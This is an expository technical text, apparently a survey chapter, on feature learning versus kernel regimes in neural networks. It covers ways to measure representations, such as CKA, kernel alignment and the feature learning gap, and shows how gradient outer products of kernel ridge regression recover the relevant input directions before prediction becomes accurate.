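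When a target depends on several directions, learning one can make the next easier to learn. Suppose the inputs have coordinates ±1 and the target is y = x₁ + x₁x₂. For a neuron σ(b·x), the gradient for the weight on x₂ is the average of y·x₂·σ′(b·x). Because x₂² = 1, the product x₁x₂ contributes the average of x₁σ′(b·x) to this gradient. That contribution is zero while b has no weight on x₁, but generally nonzero once the linear term has given b some weight on x₁. The target x₁x₂x₃ alone has no linear term to start this process.

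Abbe, Boix-Adsera and Misiakiewicz (2022) called the general condition the merged-staircase property. A target has this property if its products of coordinates can be ordered so that each adds at most one coordinate that hasn't appeared in the earlier ones. They proved that the property is necessary, and nearly sufficient, for a two-layer network trained by SGD to learn a target with few relevant coordinates from a number of examples proportional to d. If some product adds several new coordinates at once, the size of the largest jump, called the leap, takes the place of the information exponent. The running example has only one direction to find, so its staircase has a single step, the linear term.

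### Comparing kernel and feature learners

*In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (Gu, Xu and Zdeborová, 2026) compares the two approaches on in-context learning, in which a trained model infers a new task from examples in its prompt without changing its weights. Each prompt has a hidden direction. If s is an input's projection onto that direction, the input's label is (√3/2)s + (√2/4)(s² − 1) plus a little noise, so three quarters of the target's variance is linear and one quarter is quadratic. Inputs have 32 coordinates, each prompt contains 1,024 examples, and the directions in the training prompts come from a pool of only 24.

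Both models use one simplified attention layer, which combines the labels in the prompt according to how similar each example is to the new input. The kernel learner first converts every input into 559 fixed features, which cover all polynomials of degree 1 and 2. The feature learner applies attention to the raw input and passes the resulting number through a trained function. Its attention layer averages label times input over the prompt, applies a trained matrix, and projects the new input onto the result. It therefore finds the direction the same way the first gradient step does.

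The test errors below compare with an error of 1 for always predicting zero.

| Training prompts | Learner | Error, directions in the pool | Error, new directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36,864 | Feature | 0.061 | 0.421 |
| 36,864 | Kernel | 0.088 | 0.675 |
| 1,200,000 | Feature | 0.046 | 0.354 |
| 1,200,000 | Kernel | 0.037 | 0.657 |

The feature learner has 32² = 1,024 attention weights to determine, and the kernel learner has 559² = 312,481. 36,864 prompts are enough data for only the feature learner, while 1.2 million are enough for both. With the larger dataset, the kernel learner's extra weights let it fit the 24 familiar directions more closely. It still generalizes poorly, probably because those directions span three quarters of the feature learner's 32-dimensional space but only about 4% of the kernel learner's 559-dimensional space. In Gu and colleagues' calculations, the kernel learner's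 advantage on familiar directions disappears when the pool grows.

Gu and colleagues also prove that the kernel learner needs on the order of dᵏ examples per prompt to recover a degree-k component, while the feature learner recovers all degrees together from about d examples. For very large d, unlimited training data and prompts with 10d noise-free examples, their formulas give errors of 0.34 for the kernel learner and 0.14 for the feature learner. But longer prompts always help the kernel learner, while the feature learner can get worse if prompts are much longer than in training, because its curve is adjusted to the training length.

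Each measured error comes from a single training run, and the comparison is between two architectures rather than one network in two regimes. The feature learner is also built on the assumption that a single projection is enough, which happens to be true of these targets.

In *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, Tong and Pehlevan (2025) vary the richness of learning in a single architecture. Their two-layer network receives two vectors of d numbers each and must decide whether they are the same. It trains on pairs made from L different vectors, called symbols, and is tested on pairs made from new symbols.

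In the rich regime, each neuron's weights on the first vector become either parallel or opposite to its weights on the second. A neuron with opposite weights responds to the difference between the two vectors, which is zero when they are identical. This works for any vectors, so the network needs few symbols. Tong and Pehlevan's approximate formula gives an accuracy of about 97% with five symbols for any d, and simulations agree with it.

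A lazy network cannot form such neurons and has to rely on statistical differences between the two kinds of pair. Tong and Pehlevan prove that its test error is at most of order exp(−L/d²), so a number of symbols L proportional to d² is enough, where d² is 4,096 for d = 64. This upper bound does not prove that lazy networks need that many symbols, but in simulations the number they needed grew with d in a way consistent with the bound.

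Richer networks also needed fewer training shapes in two image tasks, one with random black-and-white patterns and one with shapes made of five squares. In a third task, the network had to judge whether two photographs from CIFAR-100 belonged to the same class. Here richness helped up to a point, but the richest network did worst, possibly because it overfitted the limited set of images.

### When feature learning hurts

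Feature learning is more clearly harmful in fully connected networks trained on images. In *Learning sparse features can lead to overfitting in neural networks*, Petrini, Cagnetta and colleagues (2022) trained very wide fully connected networks in both the lazy and feature-learning regimes on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10. The lazy networks had lower test error on all three datasets. Chizat and colleagues found the reverse for convolutional networks.

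Petrini and colleagues attribute the difference to sparsity. In the rich regime, the neurons gather around a limited number of directions, at most about one per training example. Each neuron computes max(z, 0), which has a kink at zero, so the predictor becomes a sum of few kinked functions. In a lazy network, the neurons stay spread over all directions, and the predictor is smoother. If the target is smooth in all directions, the sparse predictor introduces variation that the target lacks.

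The simplest test is a constant target on a sphere. Petrini and colleagues derive, with partly heuristic arguments, how fast the error falls as the number of examples n grows:

| Input dimension | Lazy | Rich |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | n⁻⁴ | n⁻⁴ |
| 3 | n⁻³ | n^(−2.5) |
| 5 | n^(−2.5) | n^(−1.75) |

In five dimensions, ten times as much data reduces the error about 316-fold in the lazy regime and 56-fold in the rich regime. Experiments matched these rates, although in two dimensions the rich network approached its rate only after very long training. When the target is rough, both regimes have the same rate. When the target ignores most input directions, as in the multi-index model, sparsity becomes an advantage because the neurons can concentrate on the few that affect the target.

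Images contain some irrelevant directions, such as pixels near the edge, and the rich networks learned to ignore them. But an image's class also hardly changes when one stretches or bends it slightly, and a small set of neurons in a fully connected network cannot easily represent this invariance. Petrini and colleagues deformed test images so that pixels moved by about one position on average, and compared the change in the output with the change caused by random noise of the same size. On all three datasets, the lazy networks were less sensitive to the deformations. This fits the explanation but does not prove it, since the experiment did not vary sensitivity independently of the training regime. The explanation also does not extend to the best convolutional networks, which become more stable under such deformations as they learn features.

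*Over-Alignment vs Over-Fitting* (2026) examines the same question more generally. Theoretical work has often concluded that stronger feature learning generalizes better, but in practice an intermediate strength tends to work best. The paper attributes part of this mismatch to training time. Stronger feature learning usually needs more steps, so conclusions about fully trained networks may not hold when training stops earlier. It also derives a trade-off between weak and strong feature learning in which the best strength depends on the data.

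## Measuring a representation separately from accuracy

Stronger feature learning can raise or lower test error, so we cannot tell from accuracy alone how far a model's features have moved or whether they have moved in a useful direction. To find out whether a representation improves before accuracy does, we need to measure it separately. Researchers compare it with the true relevant directions, with the labels or with the representation before training, or they fit a new output layer to it. These methods require different prior knowledge and can give conflicting results.

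### The angle to the true subspace

Zhu and colleagues choose the central subspace themselves, so they can measure how far an estimate is from it. Let the rows of Û be orthogonal unit vectors that span the estimated subspace, and let the rows of U⊥ be orthogonal unit vectors that span all directions perpendicular to the true one. The sine of the largest principal angle between the two subspaces is

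sin θ = ‖Û U⊥ᵀ‖

where the norm is the matrix's largest singular value. Geometrically, θ is the angle between the true subspace and whichever vector in the estimated subspace lies furthest from it. With one relevant direction, sin θ = √(1 − (û·u)²).

The sine is 0 only if the two subspaces coincide, and a single wrong direction is enough to make it 1. For example, if the target depends on x₁ and x₂ but the estimate is the plane of x₁ and x₃, the sine is 1 even though half of the estimate is right. The sine also changes little when an estimate first starts to improve. In the running example, a random direction typically has a sine of about 0.995, and raising its overlap with u from 0.1 to 0.44 only lowers the sine to 0.90. The earlier estimates, at about 24 and 8 degrees from u, have sines of 0.41 and 0.14.

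Measuring the angle between the estimated and true subspaces requires knowing the true subspace and its dimension in advance, so the measure is mostly limited to synthetic targets. Zhu and colleagues estimate the subspace from the top eigenvectors of a fitted predictor's average gradient outer product (AGOP). Their angle therefore describes the predictor and can shrink while the kernel stays fixed.

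### Kernel alignment

Kernel alignment requires only the labels. Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*, compute it as

yᵀKy / (‖K‖·|y|²)

K is the table of similarities between training inputs, and ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The numerator adds up the similarities of all pairs, each multiplied by the product of the pair's two labels. The score reaches 1 when every similarity is proportional to that product. Dividing by ‖K‖ keeps the kernel's overall size from affecting the score.

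In the running example, the kernel x·x′ treats all 100 directions alike and has an alignment of about 0.05 when there are many examples. The kernel (u·x)(u·x′) has an alignment of about 0.5, well below 1 even though it responds only to the relevant direction, because u·x accounts for only half of the variance of the labels.

A constant feature can distort the alignment score. Cortes, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2012), in *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment*, give an example in which half the points are at (−1, 0) with label −1 and half are at (1, 0) with label +1. The kernel x·x′ + 1 separates them perfectly, but its alignment is only 0.71. Subtracting the mean from every feature removes the constant and raises the alignment to 1. Cortes and colleagues also correlated alignment with accuracy across kernels on five datasets. The correlation was at least 0.94 on all five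 with centering, but −0.45 on one of them without it.

### Centered kernel alignment with the initial kernel

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares two kernels on the same inputs. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, define it as

CKA(K, L) = tr(KHLH) / √(tr(KHKH)·tr(LHLH))

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries and H = I − 11ᵀ/n subtracts the mean. If L is the label table yyᵀ, this is the centered version of kernel alignment. To measure how much training has changed a kernel, researchers instead let K be the initial kernel and L the current one. A value of 1 then means no change except possibly in overall scale and in the features' means. No labels or true directions are necessary, but one has to save the initial network.

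Rotating all the features together or rescaling them equally leaves CKA unchanged, but stretching some more than others changes it. Kornblith and colleagues argue for this sensitivity by proving that a measure unaffected by any invertible linear change could not distinguish between any two representations with as many independent features as there are examples.

A low CKA can have causes unrelated to learning. In *Decoupling Dynamical Richness from Representation Learning*, Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) trained a network on handwritten digits with a negligible learning rate and strong weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights. CKA with the initial kernel fell from 1.0 to 0.20, while training accuracy stayed near the 10% chance level, going from 10.0% to 10.2%. Outliers can also lower CKA. Suppose 1,000 points are spread evenly around the origin in a plane, and we move one of them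 very far away. CKA between the old and new kernels x·x′ drops to about 0.001. If the point moves directly away from the boundary between two classes, the classes remain as separable as before.

### A new linear fit on frozen features

One can also freeze the features φ(x), discard the model's readout and fit a new one. For a numerical label, the new weights w minimize

Σᵢ (yᵢ − w·φ(xᵢ))² + λ|w|²

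and the measure is the test error of w·φ(x). This requires labels, a penalty λ and a decision about which examples to fit. Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, fit a linear classifier to a network's last hidden layer with the same split into training and test examples that the network used. If the new classifier does better on the test examples, the features support better predictions than the network currently makes. Chou and colleagues also compute kernel alignment separately on the two sets, which can show whether the features match the labels only on examples the network has seen.

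By the end of training, the accuracy obtainable from a network's representation may differ little from the network's accuracy. In a related comparison, *The Onset of Variance-Limited Behavior for Networks* (2022) reports that kernel regression with the final NTK has a test error close to the network's in both the lazy and rich regimes.

The result also depends on what the new readout can compute. The networks in the previous section that can only compute odd functions may have features exactly along u, but a new linear readout cannot bring their error below 1.01. A readout that fits a curve to u·x could bring the error close to 0.01.

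### A kernel that changes without improving

Suppose the inputs are the four points (±1, ±1), all equally likely, and the target is y = (x₁ + x₂)/√2. A model starts with x₁ as its only feature, so its kernel is x₁x₁′. Training then replaces this feature with another.

| Feature | CKA with initial kernel | Alignment with labels | Sine of angle to true direction | Error of new linear fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
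| x₁ (initial) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.5 |
| x₂ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.5 |
| (x₁ + x₂)/√2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

For the initial kernel, yᵀKy = 8, ‖K‖ = 4 and |y|² = 4, so the alignment is 8/16 = 0.5. Replacing x₁ with x₂ changes the kernel by the maximum CKA can measure, but the alignment stays at 0.5 because x₂ explains the same share of the target as x₁. Replacing x₁ with (x₁ + x₂)/√2 changes the kernel less and solves the task. Ranking the two replacements by how much they change the kernel would therefore put the one that doesn't improve alignment first.

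### The feature learning gap

Göring, London and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, tested whether the same separation occurs in real training. They call the amount of change in a representation its feature learning strength. To measure the quality of the learned features, they define the feature learning gap for m training examples as

Δ(m) = (test error of the NTK predictor) − (test error of the network)

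The NTK predictor is kernel regression with the network's own NTK, so a positive gap means the trained network predicts better than its kernel approximation.

Göring and colleagues define the critical sample size as the point beyond which the error of any sufficiently wide network stays below a small fraction of the NTK's, typically a tenth or less. One of their targets, which has the staircase property, is a sum of eight products of ±1 coordinates chosen from 30. The products range from single coordinates to a product of seven. On this target, networks began to outperform the NTK by orders of magnitude at about 1,000 examples. The target is much harder to learn with a kernel that treats all coordinates alike, since there are about 2 million possible products of seven coordinates. The critical sample size was also near 1,000 for polynomials that depend on three directions in 20 dimensions.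 On CIFAR-10, the NTK performed about as well as the network until about 10,000 images.

They then trained networks on true and randomly shuffled labels. Shuffling destroys the relation between inputs and labels, so a network can memorize the shuffled labels but learns nothing that helps on new inputs. A measure of strength that also tracks quality should clearly distinguish the two cases.

Measuring the strength of feature learning as 1 − CKA between the initial and final NTK did not distinguish training on true labels from training on shuffled ones for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. For fully connected networks on the staircase target, this strength rose at around 3,000 examples with true labels but not with shuffled ones. When Göring and colleagues then divided the network's output by γ = 0.01, making it 100 times larger, the difference in strength disappeared, while the test error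 hardly changed.

The rescaled network must still have learned useful features, because its error would have been about as high as the NTK predictor's if its kernel had stayed fixed. However, the CKA score no longer distinguished this useful change in the kernel from the change that shuffled labels produce.

In another test, Göring and colleagues counted how many leading eigenfunctions of the last hidden layer's kernel are needed to reproduce 95% of the learned function. Strong feature learning concentrates the function in a few of them. This count also failed to distinguish training on true labels from training on shuffled labels, both on CIFAR-10 and on the staircase target. But when they measured how well the leading eigenfunctions reproduce the target instead of the learned function, the result closely tracked test error. So the last layer contained information about feature quality,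 but extracting it required knowing the target.

Göring and colleagues conclude that strength and quality are "fundamentally decoupled". The experiments show that a large change can be useless, since networks trained on shuffled labels also change. But they do not show that the two are unrelated in ordinary training. On the staircase target, strength rose with performance before the rescaling. The evidence comes from a workshop paper, which ICML lists as *Feature learning is decoupled from generalization in high capacity neural networks*. It covers image classifiers on one dataset and small fully connected networks on synthetic targets, with three runs per setting in the NTK experiments.

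The gap is a difference between two test errors, so it cannot show that a network's representation has become informative before its predictions are accurate. In the running example with 1,000 training examples, KRR's error is only somewhat above 1.01, so a network that has learned u but can only compute odd functions has a gap near or below zero. The gap is also small when the initial kernel already suits the task.

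### Later evidence on strength and quality

Later work by Nam and colleagues, who include most of the same researchers, supports the distinction. They developed a measure of feature learning strength that compares the last layer's features with the functions the network outputs, on a scale from 0 (strongest) to 1. For a ResNet on CIFAR-10, the measure was 0.031 with true labels and 0.034 with fully shuffled labels, although test accuracy was 95.0% with true labels and 9.5% with shuffled ones.

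In another of their experiments, the first ten pixels of each digit image encoded the correct label during training and a random label during testing. A fully trained network learned to rely on these pixels and generalized poorly. A network with only its last layer trained used the whole image and generalized better. Feature learning had found a direction that was highly informative in the training data but useless in the test data.

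The strength of feature learning does affect accuracy, though. *Over-Alignment vs Over-Fitting* argues for an intermediate strength, based partly on experiments with four image networks on CIFAR-100, all trained to at least 99% training accuracy. Making the output of one network 16 times smaller, which strengthens feature learning, raised its best test accuracy from 53.57% to 59.76%. Shrinking the output further lowered accuracy, and all four networks did best at an intermediate strength. According to *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025), networks that learn features more strongly also forget more of their earlier tasks when they train on a sequence of tasks.

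### What "ahead of accuracy" can mean

The claim that a representation is ahead of accuracy can refer to the number of examples, the number of training steps or the model's state at a single moment.

Zhu and colleagues fit a separate predictor for each training-set size and plot the sine of the angle and the test error against that size. The representation is ahead if the angle is small at a training-set size where the error is still large. How far ahead depends on what counts as small for each. In the running example, if θ is the angle between a unit-length estimate û and the true u, the predictor û·x has an error of 2(1 − cos θ) on the linear term, which is about 0.17 at 24 degrees and 0.02 at 8 degrees. The direction and the linear part of the prediction therefore improve together, and the representation is ahead only of the fourth-degree part.

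Atanasov and colleagues keep the training set fixed and follow a network across training steps. In networks with small initial weights, they find that kernel alignment can level off before the loss falls appreciably. This is possible because alignment does not depend on the kernel's scale. While the network's outputs are still close to zero, its loss stays near the starting value, however well its kernel matches the labels. Since the training set is the same throughout, an early rise in alignment does not mean that the network needs fewer examples.

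A comparison at a single moment keeps both the data and the training step fixed. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) examines Pythia-1B, a language model, after 1,000 training steps. Given the words "The keys to the cabinet", the model prefers "is" as the next word. When the fully trained model's readout is applied to the same internal state, the preferred word is "are". The paper calls information available if a linear probe can decode it from the internal state, and expressed if the model's own output reflects it. The gap between available and expressed information can close because the readout improves, even if the internal state stays the same. It can also open because the readout gets worse, so a gap at one moment does not show that the representation has recently improved.

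## A kernel predictor that reveals the relevant directions before it predicts well

Zhu and colleagues recover the central subspace from a fixed-kernel predictor. They fit KRR once, compute the predictor's gradient at every training input, and find the directions in which the gradients are largest on average. Under suitable conditions, recovering the subspace this way takes far fewer examples than KRR needs to predict accurately.

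### The average gradient outer product

The gradient ∇f(x) with respect to the input lists how fast a predictor's output changes as each input coordinate changes. (The NTK uses gradients with respect to the weights instead.) The average gradient outer product (AGOP) is the d × d matrix

M = E[∇f(x)∇f(x)ᵀ]

where E is the average over inputs. For a unit vector v, the number vᵀMv is the average of (v·∇f(x))², which is the squared slope of f in the direction v. The top eigenvector of M is therefore the direction with the largest average squared slope, and its eigenvalue is that squared slope.

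For a multi-index target f*(x) = h(Ux), the chain rule gives ∇f*(x) = Uᵀ∇h(Ux), so

M = Uᵀ E[∇h(Ux)∇h(Ux)ᵀ] U

Every gradient is a combination of the rows of U, so the squared slope is zero in every direction perpendicular to the central subspace. Inside the subspace, the squared slope is zero along a direction only if h never changes along that direction, and the smallest possible U contains no such direction. The range of M is therefore exactly the central subspace.

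In the running example with Gaussian inputs, the target's slope along u is 1 + 4He₃(u·x)/√24, whose mean square is 1 + 16 × 6/24 = 5. The target's AGOP is therefore 5uuᵀ, which has one eigenvalue of 5 and 99 of zero. A component of degree k with variance v adds kv to the sum of the eigenvalues, so the linear term contributes 1 and the fourth-degree term 4.

Economists were already using gradients in this way in the 1980s, but they averaged the gradient itself. If only one direction u matters, the gradient at every x is a multiple of u. Powell, Stock and Stoker point out in *Semiparametric estimation of index coefficients* that any weighted average of gradients is then also a multiple of u. Härdle and Stoker use this in *Investigating Smooth Multiple Regression by the Method of Average Derivatives* to estimate the direction without specifying the link function. For Gaussian inputs, the average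 of label times input is an estimator of this kind.

Averaging gradients can fail because positive and negative slopes can cancel, as they do for He₄(u·x), and because it gives a single vector even if several directions matter. Averaging outer products of gradients avoids both problems, since squared slopes cannot cancel and a matrix can hold many directions. Xia, Tong and colleagues (2002), in *An adaptive estimation of dimension reduction space*, proposed an estimator based on these outer products, with gradients taken from local linear fits around each data point. Such fits need nearby points, but two random ±1 inputs in 100 dimensions differ in about 50 coordinates.

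A global predictor such as KRR also has gradients and needs no neighbours. *xRFM* (2025) defines the AGOP for any predictive model and describes using it to learn features as a form of "supervised" PCA (principal component analysis). Ordinary PCA finds the directions in which the inputs vary most, while the AGOP finds those in which small changes to the input affect the output most.

For a kernel of the form K(x, x′) = g(x·x′/d), the gradient of the KRR predictor is

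∇f̂(x) = (1/d) Σᵢ βᵢ g′(x·xᵢ/d) xᵢ

where the βᵢ are the KRR coefficients. The gradient is a weighted sum of the training inputs, and the labels affect it only through these coefficients. If g(t) = t, the gradient is the same at every x and equals the coefficient vector of linear ridge regression.

### The recovery theorem

Suppose KRR has n = d^(p+δ) training examples, where p is a whole number and 0 < δ < 1. Let M≤p be the AGOP of the target's components up to degree p, and let M̂ be the AGOP of the fitted predictor, averaged over the training inputs. Zhu and colleagues prove that M̂ − M≤p shrinks to zero in operator norm as d grows, meaning that the largest error in the squared slope along any direction shrinks to zero.

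If the components up to degree p vary along every relevant direction, M≤p has r eigenvalues clearly above zero. The span of the top r eigenvectors of M̂ then converges to the central subspace, so the sine of the largest principal angle between them goes to zero. By the degree-truncation theorem, the predictor has not yet learned the components above degree p. Accurate prediction requires learning the target up to its highest degree, but the central subspace can be recovered at the first degree p that covers all its directions.

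### Why an inaccurate predictor can have informative gradients

The proof shows that the predictor's gradients do not mostly reflect its errors, even though its test error is large, because of how KRR handles what it has not learned.

When n is between dᵖ and d^(p+1), the kernel matrix K(X,X) is close to a matrix built from monomials of degree up to p, plus a multiple of the identity. The derivative g′ defines another kernel of the same type, so a similar approximation applies to the gradient. Differentiation lowers a monomial's degree by one, so the part of the predictor's gradient up to degree p − 1 matches the gradient of the target's components up to degree p, apart from small errors.

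The component of degree p + 1 also contributes to the AGOP. KRR recovers a fraction of order d^(δ−1) of each of its coefficients, and the contribution scales as the square of that fraction, d^(2δ−2). For d = 100 and δ = 1/2, this is about 1% of what the component would contribute if KRR learned it fully.

With a tiny penalty λ, the predictor fits every label almost exactly, including the noise and the unlearned fourth-degree term. It does this by adding a small bump around each training input, and the procedure measures gradients at those same inputs. But the bump at xᵢ slopes along xᵢ, which points in a random direction. Its slope in any fixed direction is of order 1/d, so the bumps add only about 1/d² to the average squared slope in that direction. For d = 100, this is about 0.0001, compared with 1 along u in the running example.

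The average over training inputs must also be close to the average over all inputs. This holds because there are more examples than monomials of degree up to p, so these monomials are nearly uncorrelated in the sample.

These arguments bound the error in each entry of M̂, but many small errors can add up. For example, if every entry of a 100 × 100 matrix is too large by 0.01, the squared slope in the direction (1, …, 1)/10 is too large by 1. Zhu and colleagues therefore rotate the coordinates so that the first r axes span the central subspace. They then bound the errors separately for entries whose two axes are both inside the subspace, both outside it, or one inside and one outside.

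The last step turns a small error in the matrix into a small angle. Let s be the smallest eigenvalue of M≤p within the central subspace. Let Δ bound the distance between M̂ and the part of M≤p that lies inside the subspace. If Δ < s/4, then r eigenvalues of M̂ stay above 3s/4 and all others stay below s/4. The Davis–Kahan theorem says that an error rotates a group of eigenvectors by little if a wide gap separates their eigenvalues from the rest. In this case it gives

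sin θ ≤ 2Δ/s

In the running example s = 1, so Δ = 0.1 guarantees an angle below 12 degrees.

The theorem's error bound also shows how slowly the guarantee takes effect. If we ignore constants, the bound is the total variance of the labels times

d^(−δ/2) + d^(−(1−δ)/2) + terms that grow with coherence

The term d^(−δ/2) shrinks as the examples increasingly outnumber the low-degree monomials, and d^(−(1−δ)/2) grows as n approaches the next whole power of d. Both equal d^(−1/4) at δ = 1/2, which is 0.32 for d = 100. For the running example, even if we set every constant to 1 and drop the coherence terms, the bound on Δ falls below s/4 only when d exceeds about 67,000. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing at d = 100, and the evidence at that size comes from experiments.

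### What the assumptions do

The inputs must have coordinates of ±1 because the proof relies on precise approximations of K(X,X). Such approximations exist for uniform inputs on the cube and the sphere, but researchers understand the Gaussian case only partially. An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Iteratively reweighted kernel machines efficiently learn sparse functions* (Zhu, Davis and colleagues, 2025), considers targets that depend on a few individual coordinates. It proves that KRR's average squared slope along each coordinate matches that of the target's components up to degree p. The proof covers Gaussian inputs only when p = 1 or 2 and δ < 1/2.

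The target must be a polynomial whose degree stays fixed as d grows, so that rare inputs with extreme values cannot dominate the averages. The number of relevant directions, r, must also stay fixed, so that errors inside the central subspace cannot accumulate.

The kernel must give positive weight to every degree up to p, since KRR cannot fit a degree that its kernel omits. The derivative g′ must also change smoothly where x and x′ coincide, because the procedure takes gradients at the training inputs. The Gaussian kernel exp(−|x − x′|²/2d) meets both conditions. On ±1 inputs it equals exp(x·x′/d)/e, which is the exponential kernel from earlier up to a constant factor. The Laplace kernel exp(−|x − x′|/√d) has a kink at x = x′, so it fails the smoothness condition.

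The coherence condition limits how much of the central subspace can lie on any one coordinate. With one relevant direction u, the coherence is d times the largest squared entry of u. It is 1 if all entries have the same size, about 7 for a typical random u in 100 dimensions, and 100 if u lies along a single coordinate. The theorem requires coherence to grow more slowly than d^(1/2 + δ/4), which is about 18 for d = 100 and δ = 1/2 if we ignore constants.

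Without this condition, the AGOP can fail to identify u. For example, if u = (1, 1, 0, …, 0)/√2, the target He₂(u·x) equals x₁x₂ on ±1 inputs. The gradient of x₁x₂ is (x₂, x₁, 0, …, 0), so the function's squared slope averages 1 in every direction in the plane of x₁ and x₂, and the AGOP cannot distinguish u from the others. No other method could either, because −He₂(v·x) with v = (1, −1, 0, …, 0)/√2 takes the same values on these inputs.

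The problem fades quickly as u spreads over more coordinates. If u has k nonzero entries of equal size, the AGOP of He₂(u·x) has these eigenvalues:

| k | Along u | In each of the other k − 1 directions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2.25 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 3.92 | 0.0004 |

At k = 4, u is already the top eigenvector by a wide margin, even though the coherence is 25, above the rough limit of 18. Coherence below that limit is therefore sufficient for recovery but not necessary.

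### Three targets

Whether recovery comes before accurate prediction depends on which directions the low-degree components contain. Three degree-4 targets illustrate this, each with a simpler term and a degree-4 term that both have variance 1 for Gaussian inputs.

The running example is the most favourable case. Its linear component is u·x, whose AGOP is uuᵀ, so the theorem applies with p = 1. In the limit of large d, slightly more than d examples reveal u, but the test error stays near 1.01 out of 2.01 until n approaches d⁴.

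The next target comes from the experiments of Zhu and colleagues and depends on two directions:

h(z) = z₁z₂ + ½He₂(z₁)He₂(z₂)

The target function has no linear component. The gradient of z₁z₂ is (z₂, z₁), and its outer product averages to the 2 × 2 identity matrix. The degree-2 component therefore varies equally along every direction in the central subspace, and the theorem applies with p = 2. The test error again stays near 1.01 until n approaches d⁴.

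In the third target, one direction appears only at degree 4:

h(z) = z₁ + He₄(z₂)/√24

The AGOP of the components up to degree 1, 2 or 3 has an eigenvalue of 1 along z₁ and 0 along z₂. KRR's top eigenvector aligns with z₁ early, but its second eigenvector is essentially arbitrary, so the sine of the largest principal angle stays near 1.

| Target | Degree that covers all directions | Examples for recovery | At d = 100 |
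|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ + He₄(z₁)/√24 | 1 | above d | 100 |
| z₁z₂ + ½He₂(z₁)He₂(z₂) | 2 | above d² | 10,000 |
| z₁ + He₄(z₂)/√24 | 4 | above d⁴ | 100,000,000 |

KRR's test error follows much the same path on the third target as on the running example, because for Gaussian inputs both targets have variance 1 at degree 1 and variance 1 at degree 4. With a few thousand examples, both fits also have one eigenvalue near 1 and the rest near zero. Someone who did not know r would conclude that only one direction matters, which is true of only one of the two targets.

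The faint trace of degree p + 1 may help KRR detect relevant directions with slightly fewer examples. For targets that depend on individual coordinates, Zhu and colleagues (2025) show that KRR can detect a coordinate that first appears at degree p + 1 once δ exceeds 1/2. For example, in x₁ + x₂x₃x₄x₅, the last four coordinates become detectable at about d^3.5 examples instead of d⁴. At d = 100, that is 10 million examples instead of 100 million, which is still close to the number KRR needs for prediction.

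A linear component can reveal at most one direction, because the linear function a·z changes only along a. The theorem therefore requires more than d² examples when r is 2 or more, even for the most favourable target.

### Experiments with a single fit

Zhu and colleagues tested the running example and the target z₁z₂ + ½He₂(z₁)He₂(z₂) with d = 100 and noise of variance 0.01. They increased the exponent α in n = 100^α, averaged results over 10 trials, and measured test error on 5,000 new inputs. They ran both targets with Gaussian and Laplace kernels on three kinds of data: ±1 inputs with random directions, Gaussian inputs with random directions, and ±1 inputs with sparse directions.

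Only two of these 12 combinations satisfy the theorem's assumptions, namely the two targets with the Gaussian kernel, ±1 inputs and random directions. In both, the sine of the largest principal angle fell to a small value as n grew, while the test error of the single fit remained relatively large. The other ten showed the same qualitative pattern, so it does not seem to require ±1 inputs or a smooth kernel.

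In the sparse runs, each direction has only about four nonzero entries, and no two directions share a coordinate. The number of nonzero entries grows as d^0.3, so for a single direction the coherence grows at least as fast as d^0.7, which exceeds the theorem's limit whenever δ is below 0.8. Recovery still succeeded, but these runs do not test every way in which high coherence can cause failure.

High coherence can distort the AGOP of the low-degree components, as in the x₁x₂ example, or increase the error in estimating it. This distortion cannot occur at the relevant degree in either target. The linear component of the running example is u·x for every u, so its AGOP is exactly uuᵀ. In the other target, z₁ and z₂ use different coordinates, are uncorrelated, and each have a mean square of 1, so the AGOP of z₁z₂ is exactly the projection onto the central subspace. The sparse runs therefore show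 only that estimation error remains manageable. A target such as He₂(u·x) with two or three nonzero entries in u would be a harder test.

The 2025 paper by Zhu and colleagues contains a similar experiment with individual coordinates. It used a Laplace kernel, inputs with d = 200 coordinates of ±1, and the target x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₁x₂x₃. KRR's test error remained large even with on the order of d² (40,000) examples. Yet even at the smallest sample size, d^0.6 (24 examples), the predictor's average squared slope was clearly largest along the first three coordinates.

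That last result depends on averaging over five runs. In a single run with 24 examples, the average of the label times the coordinate is expected to be 1 for each relevant coordinate. The sampling error has a standard deviation of about 0.4, so the largest average among the 197 irrelevant coordinates would typically be about 1.2. A single fit would therefore probably rank some irrelevant coordinates above relevant ones.

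The same experiment compared KRR with fully connected neural networks, using the networks' lowest test error over a range of widths, depths and training settings. The two methods performed about equally well up to about 600 examples, but the networks did much better between about 1,700 and 4,800. KRR's gradients thus identified the relevant coordinates at sample sizes where its predictions were far worse than the best network's.

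### Whether the information was already in the data

Since the kernel stays fixed, there is no feature learning. The relevant directions come from a separate calculation on the trained predictor and don't affect how kernel ridge regression learns.

One could also find the directions without a kernel. In the running example, ordinary linear regression fits 100 coefficients and treats the fourth-degree term as noise of variance 1. With 1,000 Gaussian inputs, the component of its error perpendicular to u has a squared length of about 1.01 × 99/899 = 0.11. The fitted coefficients are therefore about 18 degrees from u, and the test error is about 1.1. Averaging label times input gives 24 degrees. Regression does better because it fits the linear term, which otherwise adds to the sampling error.

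KRR does essentially the same thing on this target. With 1,000 examples, its predictor is close to a linear function ŵ·x, so its AGOP is close to ŵŵᵀ, whose top eigenvector points along ŵ. For the running example, the theorem therefore adds almost nothing to linear regression as a way of finding u.

Linear regression fails on z₁z₂ + ½He₂(z₁)He₂(z₂) because the target's linear component is zero, so the fitted coefficients contain only sampling error. The AGOP of KRR recovers both directions once n is above d². A direct calculation on the data works here too, and it needs fewer examples. It averages y·xxᵀ over the training set and takes the eigenvectors with the largest absolute eigenvalues. For Gaussian inputs, the expected value of this matrix is the target's average Hessian, which here has eigenvalues of +1 and −1 within the central subspace and zero elsewhere.

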